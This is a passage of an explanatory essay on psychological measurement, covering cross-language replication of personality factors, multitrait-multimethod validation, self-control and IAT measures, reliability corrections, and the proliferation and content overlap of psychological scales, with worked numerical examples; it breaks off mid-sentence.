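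De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, compared 14 sets of trait words from 12 languages. They extracted from one to six factors in each set and compared all 91 pairs of sets. On average, only solutions with up to three factors were replicable. The three factors were extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Ashton and Lee disputed the conclusion, partly over how to interpret the figures. Di Blas and her colleagues replied in *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010) that none of Ashton and Lee's arguments required them to change their conclusion.

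| Model | Broad traits |
|---|---|
| Cattell | Sixteen, including warmth, dominance and tension |
| Eysenck | Extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism |
| Big Five | Extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, openness or intellect |
| HEXACO | Honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness |
| De Raad and colleagues | Extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness |

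The figures in dispute were *congruence coefficients*, which measure how similar a factor's loadings are in two samples. If a word has the loading xᵢ in one sample and yᵢ in the other, the coefficient is

c = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Suppose that in one country a factor has loadings of 0.8 for "talkative", 0.6 for "lively", and zero for "careful" and "punctual". In a second country the loadings are 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0. The congruence coefficient between the two is 0.96, and the factor is much the same. In a third country the loadings are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The coefficient between the first and third countries is 0.71, although the third country's factor has as much to do with being careful as with being sociable. Researchers usually want at least 0.85 or 0.90. Saucier reports that comparisons between languages average about 0.75 for both five and six factors.

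Such comparisons are difficult because typically only about 30 per cent of the words in one study have counterparts in another. The comparisons also tend to favour small numbers of factors, since the broadest factors replicate most easily. So although De Raad and colleagues have good evidence that three factors replicate better than five, this does not mean that people have only three important traits.

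### Translated questionnaires

The Five-Factor Model does much better when researchers translate an existing questionnaire. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues count successful tests in more than 50 societies, mostly with students and other educated city dwellers. In Italy, translated questionnaires produced a neuroticism factor, but studies of Italian words did not. McCrae and Costa argued that lexical studies "confound differences in personality structure with differences in personality language." They may be right, but a translated questionnaire has its own bias. Its designers chose groups of questions to represent five traits, and it cannot reveal a sixth trait that none of its questions cover.

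Gurven and colleagues translated the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, for the Tsimane, who live by foraging and small-scale farming in the Bolivian Amazon. They dropped one item about having an active imagination because they could not find a phrase that people consistently understood. The Tsimane language has no word for art, so they reworded "few artistic interests" as a dislike of playing music, singing, telling stories or drawing. Only a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, so a Tsimane research assistant read the items aloud to 632 adults.

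The five factors did not appear among the Tsimane. Their average congruence with an American sample was 0.62, even after a *Procrustes rotation*, which turns the factors to match the target as closely as possible. When another 430 adults rated their husbands or wives, the average congruence was 0.56. The model fit no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish. Correcting for a tendency to agree with every statement did not help, and removing the reverse-worded items raised the congruence only to 0.76.

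Gurven and colleagues instead found two main factors, interpreting one as being sociable and helpful and the other as being hard-working. "Talkative" and "reserved" both had positive loadings on the sociable factor. This looks contradictory in English, but the Tsimane disapprove of boasting and probably took "reserved" to mean modest. The two factors were similar in the self-ratings and the spouse ratings, so they are unlikely to be random noise. However, *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, 2018), which Gurven co-authored, interpreted Tsimane ratings as evidence for a single universal factor of social effectiveness.

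The Tsimane result could mean that Tsimane personalities have a different structure or that the questionnaire works badly in interviews. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) offers evidence from other countries for the second explanation. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It uses 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, and answers from 198,356 people in many of the same countries who had chosen to take the questionnaire online. The table compares results for the same 15 items, three per trait, with those from an American sample.

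| Data | Average correlation, same trait | Average correlation, different traits | Average congruence with US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Online | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| United States | 0.45 | 0.10 | – |

In Vietnam the congruence was 0.69 in the survey and 0.98 online. National culture can't easily explain the gap, because both sets of answers came from the same country. Education does not fully explain it either, since survey respondents who had been to college fitted the model no better than the rest. Interviewers had some influence, accounting for 9 per cent of the variation in scores in a Kenyan survey that assigned them at random. Laajaj and colleagues could not find one main cause and concluded that the five factors may well be universal but are hard to recover from such surveys.

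Defenders of the five-factor model can therefore blame the measure for the model's failure among the Tsimane. They can do the same for the Ache of Paraguay, where *Dimensional models of personality disorders* mentions a similar failure. Some already allow for exceptions. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes the five factors as possibly near-universal, since few regularities hold without exception. But Gurven and colleagues point out that no theory predicts how many factors a society should have. Without one, researchers cannot tell a faulty questionnaire from a real difference in personality, just as the makers of early thermometers could not check their instruments without an independent measure of temperature.

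### What the Big Five has achieved

The Big Five has done more than any earlier model of personality to bring researchers' practices together. Before it, researchers using Cattell's test could hardly compare results with those using Eysenck's. Now most can at least say where a new scale belongs among the five traits. According to *Personalizing Mobile Apps for Health Behavioral Change According to Personality*, publications on the model rose from about 400 in 1990–1994 to about 1,600 in 2005–2009.

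Measurements of the five traits have also converged to a degree. People tend to keep their rank on the traits for years, and Gurven and colleagues cite a typical retest correlation of about 0.65 among Western adults. Among 34 Tsimane who answered twice, about a year apart, the average was only 0.43. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* reports that a short questionnaire tested in 19 countries had the same pattern of factors in every country and acceptably similar loadings, but that the intercepts were not fully equal. A difference between two countries' average conscientiousness scores might therefore reflect how people answer the questions rather than how conscientious they are.

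Big Five scores also predict life outcomes such as well-being, success at work and criminal history. Christopher Soto, a psychologist at Colby College, tried to replicate 78 published links between the traits and such outcomes. He fixed his hypotheses and analyses in advance and collected answers from more than 6,100 adults. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* reports that about 87 per cent of the links replicated, though most were weaker than in the original studies. This replication rate is high for psychology, where many well-known findings have failed to replicate.

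Soto measured both the traits and the outcomes by asking the same people about themselves. Someone who likes to present himself well may claim to be both diligent and successful, which would strengthen the link. Consistent with this, the replicated effects tended to be larger where the original study had also measured the outcome by self-report. Soto (2021) cautions that a link can replicate without generalising to different populations or measures. Conscientiousness did not significantly predict income in 10 of the 14 countries whose surveys Laajaj and colleagues analysed, although American researchers regard it as one of the best predictors of earnings. The questions worked poorly in those surveys, so the result may reflect the questionnaire rather than the value of hard work.

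Saucier found that his six factors predicted important outcomes substantially better than the Big Five alone, so successful prediction is not a reason to prefer five factors to six. If the aim is only to predict, psychologists can keep adding traits for as long as the predictions improve.

### What a personality factor might be

Researchers who get the same five scores from the same questionnaire still disagree about what the scores represent. In *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, John, Naumann and Soto (2008) ask whether the factors describe personality or explain it.

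Costa and McCrae theorize that the five factors are *basic tendencies*, which nobody can measure directly but which cause the habits and attitudes that questionnaires ask about. On this view, extraversion makes a person talkative, fond of company and cheerful, much as heat makes different thermometers rise. Adding up answers to many questions should then cancel out the peculiarities of each question.

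Allport took almost the opposite view, which *If Gordon Allport was right* defends with new data. He thought the common traits found by factor analysis were abstractions that describe an average person but not any individual. A milder version of this view is that a factor summarises many narrower dispositions. René Mõttus and colleagues showed in 2017 that single questionnaire items capture stable and partly heritable differences that remain after controlling for the broader traits. Andrew Samo and colleagues (2025) used a network method to group items from the bottom up and found six broad traits instead of five. If much of the useful information lies in the narrower traits, the number of broad ones matters less, because it depends on how coarse a summary one wants.

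A third possibility, similar to mutualism in intelligence research, is that traits are networks of behaviours and feelings that affect each other, as Angélique Cramer and colleagues proposed in 2012. People who like company go to more parties, meet more friends there, and so come to like company more. This could happen without a separate extraversion trait causing it. The connections could also depend on how people live. Gurven and colleagues cite a suggestion by the psychologist Daniel Nettle that ambition mainly benefits sociable people, so the two traits develop together, which might not happen in a society where ambition benefited people differently.

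The five-factor structure might also come partly from language. In 1966 Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students to rate classmates they had just met, and the ratings produced the familiar five factors. The students could not have known how careful or anxious these strangers were, so they presumably relied on what the words mean and assumed that anyone who looked tidy was also responsible. Word meanings cannot fully explain personality scores, because people who know someone well tend to agree in how they rate that person, and the scores predict outcomes. But a person's score can be accurate even if the correlations among the words are misleading.

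Researchers could test how much the factors depend on language by recording what people do, such as how often they speak, arrive late or lose their temper, without asking anyone to rate them. If the records formed the same factors as the ratings, the factors could not come only from the meanings of words.

The other views differ over what happens when one behaviour changes. Suppose a shy woman learns to speak up at meetings. On the network view, she should gradually become more sociable and cheerful too, beginning with whatever is most closely connected to speaking up. If extraversion is a separate cause that the training does not affect, or only a summary, nothing else has to change. To tell those two apart, researchers would need to find something that acts on the supposed cause itself, such as a drug or a set of genes, and check whether every part of extraversion changed in proportion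 to its loading. Some genetic evidence counts against a single cause. Gurven and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Kerry Jang and others, who needed two independent dimensions of genetic variation to explain each of the five factors.

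## What happens when different measures of one construct are given to the same people

Most evidence about personality comes from people's ratings of themselves or of someone they know. Patterns in the ratings could therefore come from the traits or from the way people fill in questionnaires. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to separate the two. They treated every test as a *trait-method unit*, whose scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it. To see how much each contributes, a researcher has to measure several traits in the same people, using several methods for each trait.

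### Two traits and two methods

The numbers in this table are invented. Several hundred pupils rate their own self-control and cheerfulness, and their teachers rate the same two traits. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Self-control, pupil | Cheerfulness, pupil | Self-control, teacher | Cheerfulness, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control, pupil | (0.85) | | | |
| Cheerfulness, pupil | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
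| Self-control, teacher | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Cheerfulness, teacher | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.65 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske looked first at the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, here 0.25. These should be clearly above zero, which would be evidence of convergent validity. They should also be higher than the correlations that have neither trait nor method in common, here 0.15. The invented data pass both tests. But two measures of one trait should also agree better than measures of different traits that happen to use the same method, and here the data fail badly, since 0.25 is far below 0.60 and 0.65. (A fourth test, that the traits show the same pattern of relations under every method, needs at least three traits.)

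The scores in this example depend more on who gave the rating than on which trait they rated. If the two methods share no source of error, the trait accounts for 25 per cent of the variance. The correlation of 0.15 then means that the traits themselves are related, and subtracting it from the pupils' 0.60 leaves 45 per cent of the variance for the method. Alternatively, the traits could be unrelated, and the 0.15 could come from something that influences both pupils' and teachers' ratings, such as good marks. The trait would then account for only 10 per cent of the variance and the method for 60 per cent. A researcher who had only the pupils' questionnaire could not detect the method's effect, and might conclude from the 0.60 that self-controlled children are usually cheerful.

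Campbell and Fiske found that different constructs measured by the same method often correlated more strongly than the same construct measured by different methods. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Results for rats were similar. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as the reliability of either measure. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box.

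The best data Campbell and Fiske found came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and three teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 for assertiveness, but at only 0.14 for "unshakable poise". Campbell and Fiske considered this typical of the best validity then available for personality ratings.

The design does not determine which feature of a test counts as the trait. In 1936 Robert Thorndike studied a test of social intelligence whose parts covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary, alongside a test of general mental alertness with similar parts. The three parts of the social test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31 and generally correlated more strongly with the alertness test, so they failed as measures of social intelligence. But Campbell and Fiske showed that one can also treat comprehension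 and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as two methods of measuring them. On that reading, the correlations that had counted against the social test become modest evidence of validity.

### Self-control

Self-control is roughly the capacity to override an impulse for the sake of a longer-term goal, and psychologists measure it in very different ways. In *delay tasks*, they have timed how long a child can leave one marshmallow uneaten to get two, or asked adults to choose between a dollar today and two dollars next week. In *executive function tasks*, people have to suppress an automatic response. In the Stroop task, for example, they name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, and researchers record how much the conflicting word slows them down. Other researchers ask people, or their parents and teachers, how well they resist temptation.

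*A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined data from 282 samples, totaling 33,564 participants who had completed at least two measures. The table gives the average correlations between measures of the same type and between measures of different types.

| | Executive tasks | Delay tasks | Self-report | Reports by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
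| Executive tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Delay tasks | | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Self-report | | | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Reports by others | | | | 0.54 |

Scores on different questionnaires correlate fairly well, even when different people fill them in about the same person. This is reasonable evidence that the questionnaires measure something about that person and not just a style of answering. Scores on the tasks correlate poorly with questionnaire scores, and hardly better with each other.

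Duckworth and Kern judged the evidence of convergent validity adequate, and as strong as for other psychological measures. For comparison, they pointed out that questionnaires and tests of memory problems correlate at only 0.13. The comparison is fair, but other constructs may be just as badly measured. They also found that agreement between measures hardly varied with year of publication, so it had not improved in 45 years. One reason may be that researchers mostly cite others who use the same kind of measure. *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other*, a 2026 study, found the same pattern, with moderate correlations among self-control questionnaires but very weak ones between the questionnaires and measures of how much people discount future rewards.

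In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers usually judge correlations between measures of one construct without comparing them to correlations between different constructs, so they can use the same figure to defend a construct or to reject it. Eisenberg's team therefore gave 522 people a much wider battery of 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, which included measures of personality, working memory and learning as well as self-control.

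Scores on the tasks and questionnaires were almost unrelated. Neither set could predict the other, so Eisenberg and colleagues analysed them separately and found twelve factors in the questionnaires and five in the tasks. One task factor consisted only of choices between sooner and later rewards, which were only weakly related to the other tasks.

Duckworth and Kern cite earlier findings that delay tasks predict school achievement, drug use and delinquency, and that questionnaires predict school achievement, health, wealth and crime. Eisenberg and colleagues used both kinds of measure to predict outcomes including drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income. They tested their predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the model, so that it could not appear accurate merely by fitting chance patterns. The questionnaire factors explained an average of 10 per cent of the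 variance in the outcomes, and the task factors 1 per cent.

As in Soto's study of the Big Five, the participants reported the outcomes themselves, which gives the questionnaires an advantage in predicting them. Someone who knows that he drinks heavily may call himself impulsive for that reason, and the questionnaire would then measure his drinking indirectly. But this does not explain why the tasks predicted so little. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct, though they allowed that laboratory tasks may be too artificial to capture how people behave elsewhere.

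### Noise or different attributes

Low correlations between tasks could also come from random error, since two measures of exactly the same attribute will disagree if their scores contain a lot of it. The Stroop task can rank people poorly even though almost everyone is slower when the word and the ink conflict, and laboratories replicate the effect easily. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain why in *The reliability paradox*. Experimenters want an effect that is much the same in everyone, but a ranking requires people to differ. Reliability, the share of the variance that comes from true scores, is therefore low when people differ little.

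Suppose two tasks each slow people by 60 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of error of 15 milliseconds. On the first task, people's true effects have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, so the reliability is 900/(900 + 225) = 0.80. On the second, the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, so the reliability is 100/(100 + 225) = 0.31. In a sample of 50 people, the average effect is about 13 standard errors above zero on the first task and 24 on the second. The second task therefore shows the average effect more dependably but ranks people less dependably, even though both tasks have the same measurement error.

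Hedge and colleagues gave two groups of students seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. The Stroop slowdown had a retest reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other. The flanker task, in which people respond to an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, had reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.57. A measure of how quickly people can stop a response they have already begun had 0.36 and 0.49. An impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.89 in the same groups. The low reliabilities of the tasks are partly due to subtraction. In the first group, flanker reaction times were fairly reliable both when the arrows matched (0.74) and when they conflicted (0.66), but subtracting one from the other removed much of the difference between fast and slow people while leaving the measurement error.

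Researchers can correct for this error as they do with supervisors' ratings of job performance, but using the reliabilities of both measures:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

When Hedge and colleagues corrected for measurement noise, the correlation between stopping speed and errors on another inhibition task rose from 0.52 to 0.90, so these two tasks may well measure nearly the same thing. But the correlation between the Stroop and flanker slowdowns rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, and the correlation between stopping speed and the flanker slowdown went from −0.14 to −0.31. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a single ability to control responses.

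For self-control, the same formula raises Duckworth and Kern's correlation of 0.10 between executive tasks and self-reports to roughly 0.17. This uses the average reliabilities from Eisenberg and colleagues' retest of 150 people, which were 0.45 for task scores and 0.80 for questionnaires (0.10/√(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.17). Even if both reliabilities were half as high, the corrected correlation would be only 0.33, so random error cannot account for most of the disagreement. Eisenberg and colleagues' task factors support this conclusion. They combined many scores and were reliable, but still predicted almost nothing.

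Noise matters more among the tasks themselves. Duckworth and Kern mention a study in which the average of three executive tasks correlated at 0.22 with reports by others, and the average of six at 0.30. Redesigning the tasks may also help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions that make people process the conflicting information and that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. More reliable scores would show whether the tasks really disagree or only seem to because of noise.

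Correcting a correlation for unreliability removes the effect of random error but not the influence of a shared method. If the estimated reliabilities are too low, the correction overestimates the true correlation. It can even produce impossible correlations, as happened with a test of implicit bias.

### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to measure attitudes without asking about them. In the version about race, people use two keys to sort faces as Black or White and words as pleasant or unpleasant. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant ones. In the other round the pairing is reversed. Someone who associates White people more strongly with pleasant things should find the first round easier and respond faster. The standard score, called D, is essentially

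D = (average time in the second round − average time in the first) / standard deviation of all the times

If a person averages 760 milliseconds in the first round and 880 in the second, with a standard deviation of 240, D is (880 − 760)/240 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow responders from getting large scores merely because all their times are long and variable.

Like the Stroop slowdown, D is a difference between reaction times. Greenwald and Calvin Lai put its average retest correlation at about 0.5 in a 2020 review, so a single score is a poor guide to an individual. In a 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, IAT scores correlated with behaviour towards members of other groups at only about 0.1 on average, though results varied widely between studies. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, calculates from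 that meta-analysis that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2 per cent of the variance beyond what self-reports explain. The IAT's creators have replied that small correlations can matter a lot when they affect many people, or the same person repeatedly. This is a good reason to study bias in large populations, but it does not help establish what the test measures.

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues, 2019) covered 492 studies and 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed scores on the IAT and similar tests, though usually only a little. The effects on behaviour were trivial, and changes in the scores did not account for them. If the scores measured a cause of discriminatory behaviour, changing that cause should have changed the behaviour. The procedures may instead have changed how people performed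 on the test without altering their attitudes, or the measures of behaviour may have been too crude to detect a small effect. Most of the studies lasted a single session, so they could not detect slow changes.

The creators' description of the test has become more modest. In 2013 Mahzarin Banaji and Greenwald called it "the clearest window now available into a region of the mind" that questions cannot reach. In 2020 they and other colleagues wrote that IATs measure "the strengths of associations among concepts". Schimmack, a severe critic of the test, compares this to saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true but not the reason people use one. Greenwald and Lai still wrote in 2020, however, that people may be unaware of attitudes that guide their behaviour. Even the modest description may be too strong, because performance also depends on how well people detect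 the correct response and overcome a biased association, according to the editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*. Two people with equally strong associations could therefore get different scores.

Defenders of the test have made two main replies to Schimmack. In the first, Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham argued that attitudes arise from the interaction of people and situations, so unstable scores need not be inaccurate. Schimmack answered with a study that tested more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. Their first and last IAT scores correlated at least as strongly as scores from tests closer together, which suggests a stable attitude measured with a lot of error. The students' IAT scores also agreed only slightly better with ratings they gave on the same occasion than with ratings from other years, so passing situations probably had little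 shared effect on the two measures.

Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan fitted a statistical model with separate implicit and explicit attitudes, and found that the implicit ones improved predictions. Schimmack fitted a simpler model to the same data and found no improvement. He also noted that for political orientation, the implicit and explicit factors correlated at about 0.9, which leaves little for a separate implicit attitude to explain.

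Unlike the self-control measures, the IAT and questionnaires appear to agree much better once the model removes error. This is good evidence that the IAT measures attitudes. But its creators had hoped it would measure something that questionnaires miss, and the agreement is evidence against that.

Schimmack also discusses a brain-imaging study with 12 participants that reported a correlation of 0.58 between race IAT scores and activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. If only 20 per cent of the variance in IAT scores is valid, as he estimates, the corrected correlation would be 0.58/√0.20 = 1.30. No correlation can exceed 1, so either his estimate is too low or the original correlation was inflated, which is common in such small samples.

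### Calibrating against an experiment

In *experiment-based calibration*, researchers change an attribute in a known direction and see which measure tracks the change best, to avoid only comparing imperfect measures with each other. An experimenter might teach volunteers that one tone precedes a mild electric shock and another does not, and then compare sweating, pupil size and ratings of fear. The best measure would most clearly separate the two tones. The experimenter does not need to know how afraid anyone is, only that the first tone is more frightening. Similarly, early thermometer makers could heat water and know it was getting hotter without knowing its temperature.

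Experiment-based calibration works well if all the measures respond to the same attribute, but researchers often disagree about whether they do. Dominik Bach analysed this problem mathematically in 2025. According to the University of Bonn's *New Article on Experiment-Based Calibration in Psychology Published* (2025), he found that when measures depend on different latent variables, calibration favours the measure whose variable is closest to the manipulation.

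In the example with the tones, suppose that the manipulation correlates at 0.9 with people's expectation of a shock, and that expectation correlates at 0.6 with how afraid they feel. If the tones affect fear only through expectation, they correlate with fear at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A measure of expectation and a measure of fear that each correlate at 0.8 with their own variable will then correlate with the manipulation at 0.72 and 0.43. A researcher who used calibration to choose a measure of fear would therefore wrongly pick the measure of expectation. This would happen even if that measure correlated with expectation at only 0.5, because its correlation with the manipulation would still be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

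Bach's analysis shows that the same limits apply to any comparison with a criterion, including ordinary convergent validity. A new test of self-control will look better if researchers validate it against measures of the same kind. Calibration still has an advantage because experimenters can vary the manipulation. For example, they could separately change how likely a shock is and how painful it is, and see which measures respond to each.

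A measure that does best in such an experiment may still be poor at ranking people because of the reliability paradox, so researchers who want to compare individuals would have to check its reliability separately.

The studies that Forscher and colleagues collected show how calibration could mislead. The procedures generally changed implicit measures more than self-reports, and some of the most effective ones had people practise associating concepts, which is very close to what the IAT requires. A researcher who treated the procedures as manipulations of bias would prefer the IAT, even though its scores may have changed partly because people had practised a similar task.

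## How many measures there are and how far their contents overlap

Comparing methods shows whether their scores agree, but not whether psychologists are settling on shared measures. To study that, researchers can count the instruments, check how often they are reused, and examine the content of their items.

### Counting measures

The American Psychological Association keeps a catalogue of psychological tests, PsycTests, and a database of publications, PsycInfo, which records the tests used in each study. Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, combined the two to follow constructs and measures over about thirty years. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and use most measures very few times. Matthew Davies and Jared Pickett report from the study that psychologists have published 43,000 new measures since 1993, roughly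 1,400 a year, and that 53 per cent never appeared outside the paper that introduced them. Some of those measures are recent and may still be used elsewhere.

Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, found seven measures with more than 10,000 recorded uses each. Five measure depression, alone or together with anxiety, one measures self-esteem, and one measures the symptoms of schizophrenia.

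Both teams describe how evenly researchers spread their use across measures with *Shannon entropy*. If pᵢ is the share of all uses that goes to measure i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when everyone uses the same measure. With N measures, it reaches its maximum, ln N, when all are equally popular. Dividing H by ln N gives the *normalised* entropy, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Raising e to the power of H gives the *Hill–Shannon diversity*, D, the number of equally popular measures that would produce the same entropy. The table gives these values for three imaginary fields.

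| Share of uses | H | Normalised entropy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four measures: 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.59 | 42% | 1.8 |
| Four measures: 25% each | 1.39 | 100% | 4 |
| Eight measures: 12.5% each | 2.08 | 100% | 8 |

The online supplement to *A Fragmented Field* gives a D of 1,626 for psychology as a whole. Of the five subfields listed, personality and social psychology has the highest D (919), followed by industrial and organisational psychology (671), health and clinical psychology (499), educational and developmental psychology (429) and cognitive psychology (132). A larger subfield can have a higher D simply because it studies more things, so these figures do not rank subfields by how well their researchers agree. Cognitive psychologists may also agree less than their low figure suggests. Elson and colleagues point out that researchers often change the stimuli, timing or scoring of a laboratory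 task without changing its name.

It is less clear whether fragmentation has grown. Elson and colleagues first reported that the literature was becoming increasingly fragmented, but they had normalised the entropy wrongly. Their *Author Correction* (2024) changed this to "fairly consistently fragmented", with corrected figures that show more fragmentation throughout but a smaller rise. Anvari and colleagues, who include all four of the earlier researchers, again report a trend towards greater fragmentation. The answer can depend on the index, because going from four equally popular measures to eight doubles D but leaves normalised entropy unchanged. Neither study found any movement towards shared measures. In industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, the number of constructs has more than doubled since 2013, according to *Read My Lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues,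 2026).

### What depression scales ask about

The number of measures matters more when their contents differ, as they do for depression. Psychologists and psychiatrists had published more than 280 measures of depression by 2006, according to a count cited in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*. In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017), the psychologist Eiko Fried compared seven common ones by sorting their questions by symptom, and found 52 different symptoms. Mad in America's *Are Different Depression Scales Measuring the Same Thing?* reports that 40 per cent of the symptoms, or about 21, appeared in only one of the seven measures, and 12 per cent, or about six, appeared in all of them.

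Fried measured the overlap between two scales with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of symptoms that both scales cover by the number that at least one of them covers. If one scale covers 14 symptoms, another covers 10, and they have 8 in common, the index is

8 / (14 + 10 − 8) = 0.50

The index has a lower maximum when two scales differ in length. Even if the 14-symptom scale included all ten symptoms from the shorter one, the index would be only 10/14, or 0.71. Fried found weak overlap, which researchers using this method define as a value between 0.20 and 0.39.

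Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, repeated the analysis of the seven scales and found an overlap of 0.57. They used GPT-3.5, an early language model, to assign each question to a symptom from a list of only 23, and shorter lists tend to produce more overlap. If "decreased appetite" and "increased appetite" are separate symptoms, a scale that asks about one does not match a scale that asks about the other, but the two scales match if both questions count as "changes in appetite". The overlap between two scales therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides up depression, which the scales themselves don't determine.

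Böke and colleagues also had three clinicians sort the questions independently. On an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 for adult depression but only 0.40 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. For the five other groups of questionnaires in the study, content overlap ranged from 0.34 for early signs of psychosis to 0.45 for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

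Scores on depression scales can correlate strongly even when the questions differ, because people with one symptom of depression tend to have others. *Vitamin D Deficiency and Depressive Symptomatology in Psychiatric Patients* reports correlations of 0.68 to 0.84 between three depression scales among about 380 patients in hospital with depression. These may be higher than usual, since Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, describe the correlations between depression scales as often only moderate.

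But scales can correlate across patients without being interchangeable. In the hospital study, 324 patients had clinically relevant symptoms according to one scale and 352 according to another. Scales also differ in the balance of their questions. In the Hamilton scale and two others that *The Heterogeneity of Mental Health Assessment* analyses, 43 to 56 per cent of the questions concern physical symptoms and 21 to 37 per cent concern emotions. A drug that helped patients to sleep and eat but did nothing for their mood would look more effective on these scales than on one with questions mainly about sadness, even if scores on the scales were correlated before treatment.

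### Shared names and different names

Researchers commit the *jingle fallacy* when they assume that measures with the same name capture the same thing, and the *jangle fallacy* when they assume that measures with different names capture different things. Weidman, Steckler and Tracy (2017) discussed both fallacies in emotion research and criticised the casual use of scales there.

Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". The number of planned behaviour questionnaires is easier to justify than the number of job satisfaction scales, because the theory concerns particular actions, and a questionnaire about exercise needs different questions from one about recycling.

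*Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) gives "organizational commitment" as an example of one name covering different things. Researchers distinguish three kinds: staying because one is attached to the employer, because one feels obliged to, or because one would lose too much by leaving. In one meta-analysis, the first two correlated at about 0.63, but the third was much more weakly related to either.

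Hartman also gives examples of scales that have different names but may measure the same thing. A scale of work passion includes the item "My work is a passion for me", and a scale of love of one's job includes "My work is more than a job to me, it is a passion". Very few employees would agree with one and not the other.

Correlations help to identify duplicates, but they can make two constructs look more distinct or more alike than they are. Suppose scales of passion and love of one's job correlate at 0.70, which looks low enough for two constructs. If their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.75, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.70/√(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.90. Bowling and colleagues think many redundant constructs survive because researchers ignore measurement error. But the correlation may be high only because the same people filled in both questionnaires, in which case the correction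 could make two distinct attributes look like one.

### Comparing scales by their wording

Language models can compare thousands of scales without anyone answering them. Wulff and Mata (2025) used such models to turn questionnaire items, whole scales and construct names into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The material included the International Personality Item Pool, a large public collection of personality questions. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their *cosine similarity*, which has the same formula as the congruence coefficient used to compare personality factors.

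Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let "I have trouble concentrating" be (3, 1), "I find it hard to focus" be (4, 1) and "I feel sad" be (1, 3). The similarity of the first two sentences is (3 × 4 + 1 × 1)/(√10 × √17), or 0.997. The similarity of "I have trouble concentrating" and "I feel sad" is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(√10 × √10), or 0.60.

Analysts look for jangle by searching for scales with similar items but dissimilar names, and for jingle by searching for scales with similar names but dissimilar items. They have to choose a cutoff for similarity. One rule that Hartman mentions counts the most similar 20 per cent as overlapping, so applying it would show overlap in any collection of scales, however varied.

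Wulff and Mata found that embeddings can predict empirical relations between measures, and they used them to propose simpler taxonomies with less duplication. Embeddings can even predict a scale's reliability. If the wording of ten items suggests an average correlation of 0.30 between them, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of

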